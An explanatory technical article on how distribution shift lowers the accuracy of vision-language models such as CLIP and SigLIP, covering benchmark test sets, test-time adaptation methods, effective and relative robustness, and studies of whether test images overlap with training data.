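# Accuracy loss under test-time distribution shift in vision-language models, and how to respond at inference time

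## What distribution shift is and how vision-language models classify images

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can lower the accuracy of any image classifier, including vision-language models. These models train on images paired with text, often hundreds of millions of pairs from the web. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and most research on the subject still uses it.

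In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got 88% accuracy. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple classifier, does better. CLIP does well on digitally rendered text, which is common on the web, but the researchers found almost no images resembling MNIST digits in its training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning. It relies instead on a training set so large and varied that most images it receives will resemble something in it, which fails for MNIST.

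### How CLIP works

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries. They included at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep the subjects roughly balanced.

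Training uses batches of N = 32,768 image-text pairs, without class labels. Matching every image in a batch with every text gives N² combinations, of which only N are real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the two embeddings for the real pairs and lower it for the other N² − N. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.)

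To classify, someone writes down the candidate classes and puts each name into a template such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each of these prompts into a class text embedding. The prediction is the class whose text embedding lies closest to the image embedding. This is zero-shot classification, so called because it needs no training on the task at hand. Written out, for an image x with embedding **f** and classes 1 to C with text embeddings **t**₁ to **t**_C:

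$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{t}_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp(\cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{t}_c)/\tau)}$$

The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Training adjusts τ along with the model's other parameters, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable above that.

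This example uses three classes, τ = 0.01 and invented cosines. The first pair of columns is for a photograph of a dog, and the second is for a pencil sketch of the same dog.

| Class | Photo: cosine | Photo: probability | Sketch: cosine | Sketch: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.280 | 87.6% | 0.240 | 57.4% |
| wolf | 0.260 | 11.8% | 0.235 | 34.8% |
| cat | 0.230 | 0.6% | 0.220 | 7.8% |

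The model predicts "dog" for both images, but the margin over "wolf" shrinks from 0.020 to 0.005, so it could label a slightly odder sketch "wolf". With τ = 1, each class would get a probability of about one third for either image. Only the differences between cosines matter, so the probabilities would have stayed the same if all three cosines had fallen by the same amount. An image can therefore be quite unlike the training data and still get the right label, provided its similarity to every class name has fallen by about the same amount.

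The prompts are part of the classifier, so their wording affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, "crane" in ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification, can mean the machine or the bird. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name, and another 3.5 by averaging the text embeddings of 80 different prompts. Most later benchmarks use the single template, but some don't, so two papers can report different baselines for the same model just because their prompts differ.

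The version of CLIP affects accuracy more. Its image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches (ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels). *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports ImageNet accuracy of 58.2% for the ResNet-50 version and 66.7% for ViT-B/16, both with the single template. A related model, SigLIP, also has an image encoder and a text encoder but trains them with a sigmoid loss instead of a softmax loss.

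### Three kinds of shift

A labelled dataset has a distribution over pairs of an image x and a label y. It factors as P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y), where P(y) describes how often each class appears and P(x | y) describes what its images look like, and either factor can change.

In one kind of distribution shift, the distribution of images within a class, P(x | y), changes but the labels stay correct. For example, a polar bear photographed on grass is still a polar bear. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimals, a test set built around this example, with animals on their usual backgrounds in one half and on unusual ones in the other. It is hard to change only one thing about a photograph, however. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy on such benchmarks mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species, whereas earlier work attributed it to the background.

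Class frequencies can also change while each class looks the same as before, which is called label shift. A wildlife camera beside a river might photograph almost nothing but herons for a week and then almost nothing but deer. Huang and colleagues simulate this by dividing a test set into time slots and spreading each class unevenly over them, with a parameter α that controls how unevenly. As α approaches 0, all images of one class arrive before the next class begins. The images are the same as in the ordinary test, so any change in accuracy must come from their order. A classifier that treats each image separately, as plain CLIP does, gives the same answers in any order.

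The third case is an image whose class is missing from the list. The softmax spreads all of its probability over the classes it has, so it cannot return "none of these". Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test set of such images, ImageNet-O. It contains, for example, pictures of a T. rex, which is not an ImageNet class, although triceratops is. To make the set hard they kept only images that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet assigned to some ImageNet class with high confidence. (They call this a shift in the label distribution, which invites confusion with label shift in the sense above.)

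With CLIP, the user chooses the list of classes, and a bad list can do harm. Radford and colleagues had CLIP sort photographs of faces into classes for race and gender, plus three crime-related classes such as "thief" and four non-human ones such as "gorilla". CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged 3 to 9 in a crime-related or non-human class. Adding the class "child" reduced this to 4.3%, with the same model and images.

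### The test sets

Most measurements of shift in this field come from a few related test sets. The class and image counts below for the ImageNet sets, except ImageNet-C, come from *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of adaptation methods.

| Test set | Contents | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary web photographs; the reference set | 1,000 | 50,000 |
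| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by ImageNet's own procedure | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong | 200 | 7,500 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys, origami and other renditions | 200 | 30,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches, mostly without colour or texture | 1,000 | 50,889 |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather or digital damage | 1,000 | 50,000 per corruption and severity |
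| CIFAR-10-C | Small 32 × 32 pixel photographs with the same kinds of damage | 10 | 10,000 per corruption and severity |
| CIFAR-100-C | The same, with finer classes | 100 | 10,000 per corruption and severity |

ImageNet-V2, -A, -R and -Sketch are the four natural-shift sets. They are natural because their images are new, whereas ImageNet-C uses an algorithm to alter existing images. The four sets test very different things.

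ImageNet-V2 has the mildest shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected pictures uploaded to the same photo-sharing site in a similar period and gave the labelling workers the original instructions. Accuracy still fell, which they attribute to slightly harder pictures because they could recover the original figures almost exactly by using only the easiest images from their candidate pool.

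ImageNet-A is deliberately hard. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs and removed those that ResNet-50 classifiers recognised, which left 8,925. They narrowed these to a shortlist of 1,452 with more varied errors, then picked 80 by hand. They estimate that people still classify about 90% of the finished set correctly. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is bound to do very badly on it, because the images were chosen from those that such classifiers got wrong. Comparing such a network with CLIP on ImageNet-A therefore favours CLIP.

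ImageNet-C accuracies also need care when compared, because papers calculate them differently. Each corruption comes in five severities. Huang and colleagues use 15 corruptions and report only the highest severity, while *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) counts 19 and averages over all five.

Then there are ten sets that researchers use together under the name "fine-grained", again with the counts that Sheng and colleagues give.

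| Test set | Contents | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | Everyday objects | 100 | 2,465 |
| Pets | Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,669 |
| Cars | Car models | 196 | 8,041 |
| Flowers | Flower species | 102 | 2,463 |
| Food101 | Dishes | 101 | 30,300 |
| Aircraft | Aircraft variants | 100 | 3,333 |
| SUN397 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 397 | 19,850 |
| DTD | Textures, such as "striped" | 47 | 1,692 |
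| EuroSAT | Satellite images of land use | 10 | 8,100 |
| UCF101 | Human actions, as still frames from videos | 101 | 3,783 |

The name fits about half of the ten datasets. Cars and Aircraft require telling similar things apart by small differences, but EuroSAT has ten broad classes and is difficult because its pictures come from a satellite. None of the ten datasets is an altered version of a reference set, so a low score on one does not by itself measure a loss of accuracy, since the task may just be hard.

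### Adapting at test time

Test-time adaptation means changing a model or its predictions during use, based only on unlabelled test images as they arrive, without access to the training data. PromptAlign, one of the methods that Huang and colleagues test, partly departs from the restriction on training data because it relies on statistics computed beforehand from ImageNet images. Sheng and colleagues left such methods out of their benchmark, along with those that use a large language model or an image generator, to keep the comparison fair.

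Without labels, a method needs some other signal of whether a prediction is any good. The usual one is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally probable. In the example above, using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.40 for the photograph of the dog and 0.88 for the sketch, out of a maximum of 1.10. Many methods adjust the model to lower entropy, in the hope that confident predictions are more often right. This is often true but not guaranteed. ImageNet-O, for example, consists entirely of images that a classifier got wrong with high confidence.

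A second signal is the pseudo-label, the model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. For the sketch this would be "dog", and a method would adjust the model to favour "dog" for similar images. If the animal was really a wolf, the adjustment reinforces the mistake.

A single image provides little information, so many methods first make altered copies of it, called views, by cropping, flipping or otherwise changing it. Sheng and colleagues use 64 views per image, one only lightly altered and 63 made with AugMix, which mixes random distortions. A method can average the predictions over the views and compute the entropy of the average, which reflects both uncertainty within views and disagreement between them. For example, if the prediction is "dog" with certainty for one view and "wolf" with certainty for another, each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average is half and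 half, with an entropy of 0.69.

Methods that adapt a model at test time commonly change its normalization layers. A normalization layer subtracts a mean μ from each feature x, divides by a standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β, giving γ(x − μ)/σ + β. These scales and shifts are a tiny share of a network's parameters, but they affect every feature that passes through these layers. Tent, a method from 2020, updates only γ and β to lower the entropy of the model's predictions.

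Test-time adaptation began with classifiers that had one fixed list of labels. Early methods re-estimated the means and deviations in the normalization layers or minimized entropy. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of entropy and pseudo-labels in vision-language models back to that work.

Methods differ in what they remember. Episodic adaptation uses one test image, makes its prediction and then resets, so that the next image starts from the original model. Online adaptation carries something forward from earlier images, either in changed parameters or in a store of past examples kept outside the model. (Usage varies slightly: Dong and colleagues also call it episodic when a method adapts to a small batch of images and then starts afresh.)

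An episodic method gives an image the same answer wherever it falls in the stream, apart from any randomness in the views. An online method can use information from more images as the stream goes on, but its answer for a given image depends on which images came before. For example, after a week of heron images, it might classify the first deer differently than it would have without them.

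## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

Accuracy loss under distribution shift is a model's accuracy on a reference set minus its accuracy on a shifted set. This difference means little unless the images are the only thing that changes between the two evaluations.

### Running the comparison

1. Fix the model's weights, the prompt template and the preprocessing (resizing, cropping and normalizing the images).
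2. Choose a reference set and a shifted set with labels of equal quality.
3. Reduce both sets to the classes they share, and give the model only those class names.
4. Compute both accuracies and their difference, with intervals.

The first step can go wrong even when two groups intend to run the same test. Sheng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both ran the ResNet-50 version of CLIP with the template "a photo of a" plus the class name. Their averages over the four natural-shift sets are almost identical, at 40.70% and 40.71%. On Food101, however, they got 73.96% and 75.37%, a difference of 1.4 points, and many adaptation methods gain no more than that. Something other than the model and template must have differed, perhaps the preprocessing or the wording of the class names.

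Label errors can be mistaken for accuracy loss, because a correct prediction counts as wrong when the label is wrong. If 5% of the labels in the shifted set are wrong and those in the reference set are all correct, a perfect model appears to lose 5 points. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used test sets with natural distribution shifts that people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial accuracy gap. They cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

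The third step is easy to skip, but skipping it can reverse the result. In Huang and colleagues' tables, CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 66.72% on ImageNet, which contains photographs, and 73.98% on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, toys and origami. These scores aren't directly comparable because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ImageNet-R has 200, so the model has 800 fewer wrong answers to choose from on ImageNet-R. In the earlier example of the pencil sketch, deleting "wolf" from the list would raise the probability of "dog" from 57% to 88% with the same image and model. The 200 classes may also be easier or harder than the average ImageNet class, which would distort the comparison further.

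The solution is to keep only the ImageNet photographs of those 200 classes and classify them with the same 200 names. If CLIP scored 90% on them (an invented figure), its accuracy would fall 16 points from photographs to renditions, instead of rising 7 points as it does in the raw scores. Taori and colleagues matched the classes this way for ImageNet-A and other test sets that cover only some ImageNet classes.

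For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For CLIP ViT-B/16, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.4 points on ImageNet, ±1.0 on the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2 and ±1.1 on the 7,500 of ImageNet-A. If accuracy is 60% on 500 labeled images from a deployment, the interval is ±4.3 points, which is too wide to establish a loss of three points. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 2,300 images. Taori and colleagues used stricter 99.5% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are computed directly from the binomial distribution and so remain valid for small sets and for accuracies near 0% or 100%.

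Either kind of interval reflects only chance variation among images from one source. If all 500 images come from the same camera, the interval does not apply to images from a second camera.

### Losses on natural shifts

The table gives zero-shot accuracies in percent, with no adaptation. The CLIP columns come from Huang and colleagues (2026) and the SigLIP column from Sheng and colleagues (2025).

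| Test set | Classes | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 58.15 | 66.72 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | 51.51 | 60.86 | 68.43 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 33.35 | 46.08 | 66.57 |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 21.84 | 47.87 | 45.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 56.12 | 73.98 | 89.30 |
| Average of the four shifted sets | | 40.71 | 57.20 | 67.34 |

Subtracting the average score on the four shifted sets from the ImageNet score gives a loss of 9.5 points for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 8.4 for SigLIP. Two of the shifted sets have only 200 classes, so these losses mix the effect of the shift with the effect of having fewer classes. The similar losses therefore don't establish that the two models are about equally robust.

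ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all of ImageNet's classes, so the raw drop from ImageNet accuracy is a fair measure on both. CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 5.9 points on ImageNet-V2 and 20.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, while SigLIP loses 7.3 and 9.1. The average loss on these two sets is about 13 points for CLIP and 8 for SigLIP, so the models are less alike than the usual average suggests. SigLIP's advantage comes from the sketches. On ImageNet-A it scores slightly lower than CLIP, even though it scores 9 points higher on ImageNet. The models differ in both training data and loss function, so we can't tell from these scores which of those factors explains the difference.

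A single average is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in any particular deployment. Someone classifying product drawings needs the sketch score and can largely ignore ImageNet-A. Newer encoders, such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder (both from 2025), need their own measurements, because even CLIP and SigLIP models of the same nominal size have very different accuracy profiles.

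Averages also differ in whether they include ImageNet, and only those without it describe performance under shift. Sheng and colleagues report both for SigLIP, 69.01% with ImageNet and 67.34% without it. Huang and colleagues leave ImageNet out of the averages in their tables but include it in some they quote in the text, so the adaptation method TPS averages 63.01% in the table and 64.46% in the text.

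The ten fine-grained datasets are separate tasks, so the average accuracy across them doesn't measure a loss. Huang and colleagues still list CLIP ViT-B/16's average of 63.76% as a drop of 2.96 points from ImageNet, although its scores on individual datasets range from 23.76% on Aircraft to 93.31% on Caltech101.

### Losses on corrupted images

ImageNet-C allows a cleaner comparison because it uses ImageNet's own photographs and classes. Huang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 25.51% for CLIP ViT-B/16 across 15 corruptions at the highest severity, a loss of 41.2 points. The ResNet-50 version fell from 58.15% to 11.26%. These losses are several times the average loss on the natural-shift sets.

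Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made similar measurements in *BATCLIP* before proposing an adaptation method of that name. The table gives their results for CLIP ViT-B/16 at severity 5, in percent. The group averages are calculated from their scores for the individual corruptions. "Digital" covers low contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression, and "weather" includes changes in brightness.

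| Images | Undamaged | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 44.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6 | 22.1 | 38.4 | 49.2 | 30.0 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet | 67.7 | 11.9 | 21.4 | 38.1 | 23.5 | 24.5 |

Noise lowers accuracy the most on all three sets, and weather the least. Individual corruptions differ even more than these categories do. On ImageNet-C, CLIP's accuracy is 54.2% under the strongest brightness change but 11.2% under the strongest Gaussian noise. The overall average weights every corruption equally, even those a given camera never produces. For a deployment, it makes more sense to look at accuracy on the corruptions that actually occur.

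Maharana and colleagues tested all five severity levels, with 5 the worst, and found that accuracy falls as severity rises with both a ResNet-101 and a ViT-B/16 image encoder. For most corruptions, even level 1 causes a noticeable drop. Accuracy loss is therefore worth measuring even when a camera is only slightly noisy, although the loss should be well below 40 points.

When the same researchers tried several prompt templates chosen to suit the images, at severity 5 and with four image encoders, average accuracy barely changed. Using a larger encoder helps much more. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 39.55% on ImageNet-C, about 15 points above ViT-B/16, though it still misclassified most of the images.

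The accuracy losses in the two papers differ by about two points. Maharana and colleagues report slightly higher accuracy on undamaged ImageNet (67.7% against 66.72%) and slightly lower accuracy on ImageNet-C (24.51% against 25.51%). They used 5,000 images per corruption, and that sample size alone gives an interval of roughly ±1.2 points for a single corruption. In both papers, severe corruption removes more than half of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

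### Effective and relative robustness

A raw loss also depends on the model's initial accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted set, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses far more accuracy but is still more accurate on the shifted set. Judging its robustness requires knowing how well models with 90% standard accuracy usually do on that set.

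One study evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Of the classifiers, 78 were standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any special measure for robustness. When each standard model's accuracy on ImageNet is plotted against its accuracy on a shifted test set, the points fall close to a line. For ImageNet-V2, the fit has an r² of 1.00 after rounding, so standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly. For ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, the r² is 0.95.

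The line is straight only after a change of scale. Each accuracy *a*, written as a fraction, becomes its logit:

$$\text{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors and moves the logit by 0.70, whereas going from 50% to 51% moves it by only 0.04. It also prevents the line from predicting accuracies above 100%. With slope *m* and intercept *b*, fitted on the standard models alone, the predicted accuracy on the shifted set for a model with standard accuracy *x* is

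$$\beta(x) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(m \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model *f* beats this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set. A model on the line has ρ = 0, however much accuracy it loses.

For example, suppose an invented line has slope 1.1 and intercept −0.9, and a model has 75% standard accuracy. The logit of 0.75 is 1.099. Multiplying by 1.1 and subtracting 0.9 gives 0.308, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 57.7% on the shifted set. If the model actually scores 67% on that set, it has about 9.3 points of effective robustness, though it has still lost 8 points from its standard accuracy.

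A model with high effective robustness can still be a worse choice than an ordinary model. On the same line, an ordinary model with 82% standard accuracy would score 68.3% on the shifted set, higher than the model at 67%, even though its effective robustness is zero.

Effective robustness can even rise while a model gets worse. For this reason Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, for a model *f′* made by applying some intervention to a model *f*:

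$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose the 75% model in the example originally scored 78% on the standard set and 69% on the shifted one, and extra training on noisy images changed those scores to 75% and 67%. The line predicts 62.1% on the shifted set for the original model, so the training raised effective robustness from 6.9 to 9.3 points. But relative robustness is 67 − 69 = −2 points, and the user would have been better off with the original model. A useful intervention must have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

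In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 86 models that used a robustness intervention, such as training on altered images or on adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier). When the shift came from collecting a dataset differently, as with ImageNet-V2, few of these interventions raised accuracy much above the level expected from the model's accuracy on the original test set.

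Adversarial training did help with small changes between neighbouring video frames, and models trained this way averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one test set. But, as in the invented example above, the ResNet-50 models with this training were considerably less accurate there than the ordinary network, averaging −8.5 points of relative robustness.

Training on much more data was the main exception, but it did not always help. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness, and models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23. When the researchers cut the number of images per class by factors of up to 32, or trained on fewer classes, accuracy changed but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not.

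Results were better on ImageNet-R. Some models trained on extra data reached 29.1 points of effective robustness, and one combination of image-altering techniques reached 11.2 without extra data. The finding that little improves robustness therefore applies more to changes in data source than to changes in image style.

Resistance to corruption was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24. Someone who expects images from a new source can't rely on an ImageNet-C score and needs test images from a similar shift.

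A single line doesn't fit the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy, so Taori and colleagues fit two, which meet at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select ImageNet-A's images. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. For more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 on ImageNet-A. A large gain on ImageNet-A can therefore reflect a modest improvement in ImageNet accuracy.

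### CLIP's original robustness claim

The following year, Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models lay far above the line for standard ImageNet models and shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. Extra data had typically added only one or two points on shifts like ImageNet-V2, so this was a much larger improvement, and it accounts for much of CLIP's reputation for robustness.

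The comparison has a complication, however. The standard models had trained on ImageNet, so their accuracy on its test set partly reflects habits of that particular dataset, which are less useful elsewhere. Zero-shot CLIP had no such training and therefore has less of an advantage to lose. Some of its height above the line may come from a lower score on ImageNet rather than a higher one on the shifted sets. (There is also the separate question of whether the shifted images were new to a model trained on 400 million pictures from the web.)

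Even if the claim holds in full, it is only about performance relative to other classifiers. CLIP ViT-B/16 still loses 20.6 points on sketches and 41.2 under severe corruption. Deciding whether to deploy a model requires its accuracy on the shifted set. Effective robustness is more useful for research into what makes models robust, and computing it for a new dataset requires first scoring a range of comparison models to fit the line.

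### The two main benchmarks

Most of the comparable figures on test-time adaptation for CLIP come from two benchmarks, each of which reimplements the methods in a shared codebase. Sheng and colleagues built TTA-VLM (2025) because papers in the field often copied baseline scores from one another even though their weights, prompts and evaluation procedures differed. Huang and colleagues built TTABC (2026) to find out where the gains from adaptation come from.

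| | TTA-VLM | TTABC |
|---|---|---|
| Models | CLIP with three image encoders, SigLIP, and three fine-tuned versions of CLIP | CLIP ViT-B/16 by default, also ResNet-50 |
| Methods | 8 episodic, 7 online | More than 20 |
| Test sets | ImageNet, four natural-shift sets, ten fine-grained sets | The same, plus ImageNet-C and streams with label shift |
| Prompt | "a photo of a" plus class name | The same by default |
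| Views per image | 64 for episodic methods | 64 by default for methods that use views |
| Test stream | Fixed order, one image at a time | Batches of 64 for methods that need batches |
| Method settings | Those recommended for each method | Common defaults, with method-specific settings where needed |
| Other measurements | Calibration, detection of unknown classes, resistance to adversarial images | Running time and memory on one type of GPU |

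Neither benchmark holds everything fixed. In TTA-VLM, some online methods receive the 64 views and others receive a single lightly altered copy of each image. Sheng and colleagues ran one method, DMN, both ways with CLIP ResNet-50. It averaged 41.0% on the natural-shift sets with the single copy and 44.5% with the views. The 3.5-point difference comes from the input, so comparing two online methods with different inputs doesn't isolate the effect of the methods.

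Three of the methods in TTABC use text or training that the table's baseline, plain CLIP with a single prompt template, lacks. TPS uses class descriptions written partly with GPT-4, OnZeta uses seven prompt templates, and PromptAlign starts from a version of CLIP already fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet images. Part of their advantage may therefore come from better text or from the earlier fine-tuning, and a fairer baseline would give plain CLIP the same text or fine-tuning.

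The accuracy tables in both benchmarks also lack intervals, and Huang and colleagues used one random seed throughout. The interval formula given earlier produces intervals that are too wide for comparing two methods on the same images, since both methods are right or both are wrong on most images. If *b* is the number of images that only the first method gets right and *c* is the number that only the second gets right, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately √(*b* + *c*)/*n* when the difference is small.

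For example, suppose an adapted model corrects 300 of CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images and introduces 225 new ones. It gains 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of about ±0.6, so the gain is probably real for images of this kind. If it had corrected 1,000 mistakes and introduced 925 new ones, the gain would be the same, but the interval would be ±1.1 and chance alone could explain the gain. Accuracy tables don't include these two counts, so anyone running such a comparison should save the prediction for every image.

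## Checking whether the test images are really new to the model

CLIP ViT-B/16 correctly classifies 74% of the renditions in ImageNet-R. It may have learned from photographs what a goldfish looks like and be able to recognise one in a cartoon, or it may have trained on thousands of cartoon goldfish. ImageNet-R's styles were new to models trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training data came from.

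The answer matters most to people who work with images unlike most of those on the web, such as thermal images. A good score on ImageNet-R is encouraging for them if CLIP can recognise objects in unfamiliar styles, but it has little bearing on their images if CLIP must have been trained on a style to recognise objects in it.

### The case for each explanation

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers study LAION-400M instead, an open collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) searched LAION-400M for near-duplicates of test images, copies that differ only by small shifts or crops. It found near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set had near-duplicates of only 18. For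 98% of the sketches and 88% of the images in ImageNet-R, the most similar training image was in LAION-400M rather than in ImageNet.

Accuracy also rises with similarity to the training images. A CLIP model trained on LAION data classified about 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training image was quite different (a cosine similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% when the training data contained a copy. CLIP's poor result on MNIST, whose digits resemble almost nothing in its training data, fits this pattern.

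The rarity of duplicates is one argument for generalisation. Even if a model had memorised every duplicate, they would account for at most 3 points of accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and 1 point on ImageNet-R. Clear, conventional drawings are also easier to recognise and more likely to have lookalikes online, so accuracy could rise with similarity even if exposure made no difference. In addition, CLIP recognises sketches far better than ImageNet-trained models that match it on photographs. Separating generalisation from the effect of exposure requires changing the training data and retraining the model.

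### Which part of CLIP's training makes it robust

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might explain its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. The results of Taori and colleagues had already ruled out the number of images, because it affected accuracy but not effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts).

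One study tested whether training with text makes CLIP more robust by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. It compared a model trained on these images with their text, as CLIP is, with another trained on the same images with class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the first model from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

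They also ran the reverse test on 15 million Flickr images, a collection on which CLIP training does produce a robust model. They trained an image network without any text by teaching it to match altered copies of the same picture, then turned it into a classifier using the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets, while CLIP training on the same collection gave 37.9% and 19.9%. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although text was used only to supply labels.

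Prompts and the loss function didn't explain the robustness either. Across more than a hundred combinations of templates and class names, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell sharply, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation is the choice of training images. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of these images, but a more diverse collection is also more likely to contain images like those in the test sets. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the gain comes from exposure to similar images or from generalisation to new ones.

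### Removing training images that resemble the test images

In their 2023 experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues made LAION as dissimilar to each test set as ImageNet is. They measured the similarity *s* of two images as the cosine similarity of their embeddings in a CLIP model. For each test image *t*, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and used that similarity as a cutoff:

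$$c(t) = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x)$$

They then deleted every LAION image *x* with *s*(*t*, *x*) > *c*(*t*) for at least one test image *t*. For example, suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it. This step then removes every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to the sketch, including copies of it and very similar violin sketches.

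The researchers removed duplicates within LAION, then combined the remaining 200 million images with ImageNet's training images. They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on this collection and again after each round of deletions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Images deleted for this set | Before deletion | After deletion for this set | After deletion for all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
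| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.34 million | 50.21 | 44.78 | 44.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.74 million | 72.90 | 69.48 | 67.88 |
| ImageNet | 0.38 million | 68.66 | 68.62 | 68.05 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.27 million | 59.70 | 59.84 | 58.61 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 43.99 | 43.73 | 44.39 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.33 | 22.99 | 22.15 |

Accuracy fell most on sketches, by 5.4 points after the deletions for ImageNet-Sketch alone and by 6.1 points after the deletions for all six test sets. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the retrained CLIP was still about 30 points ahead. The advantage of training on LAION therefore can't come mainly from training images that closely resemble particular test images.

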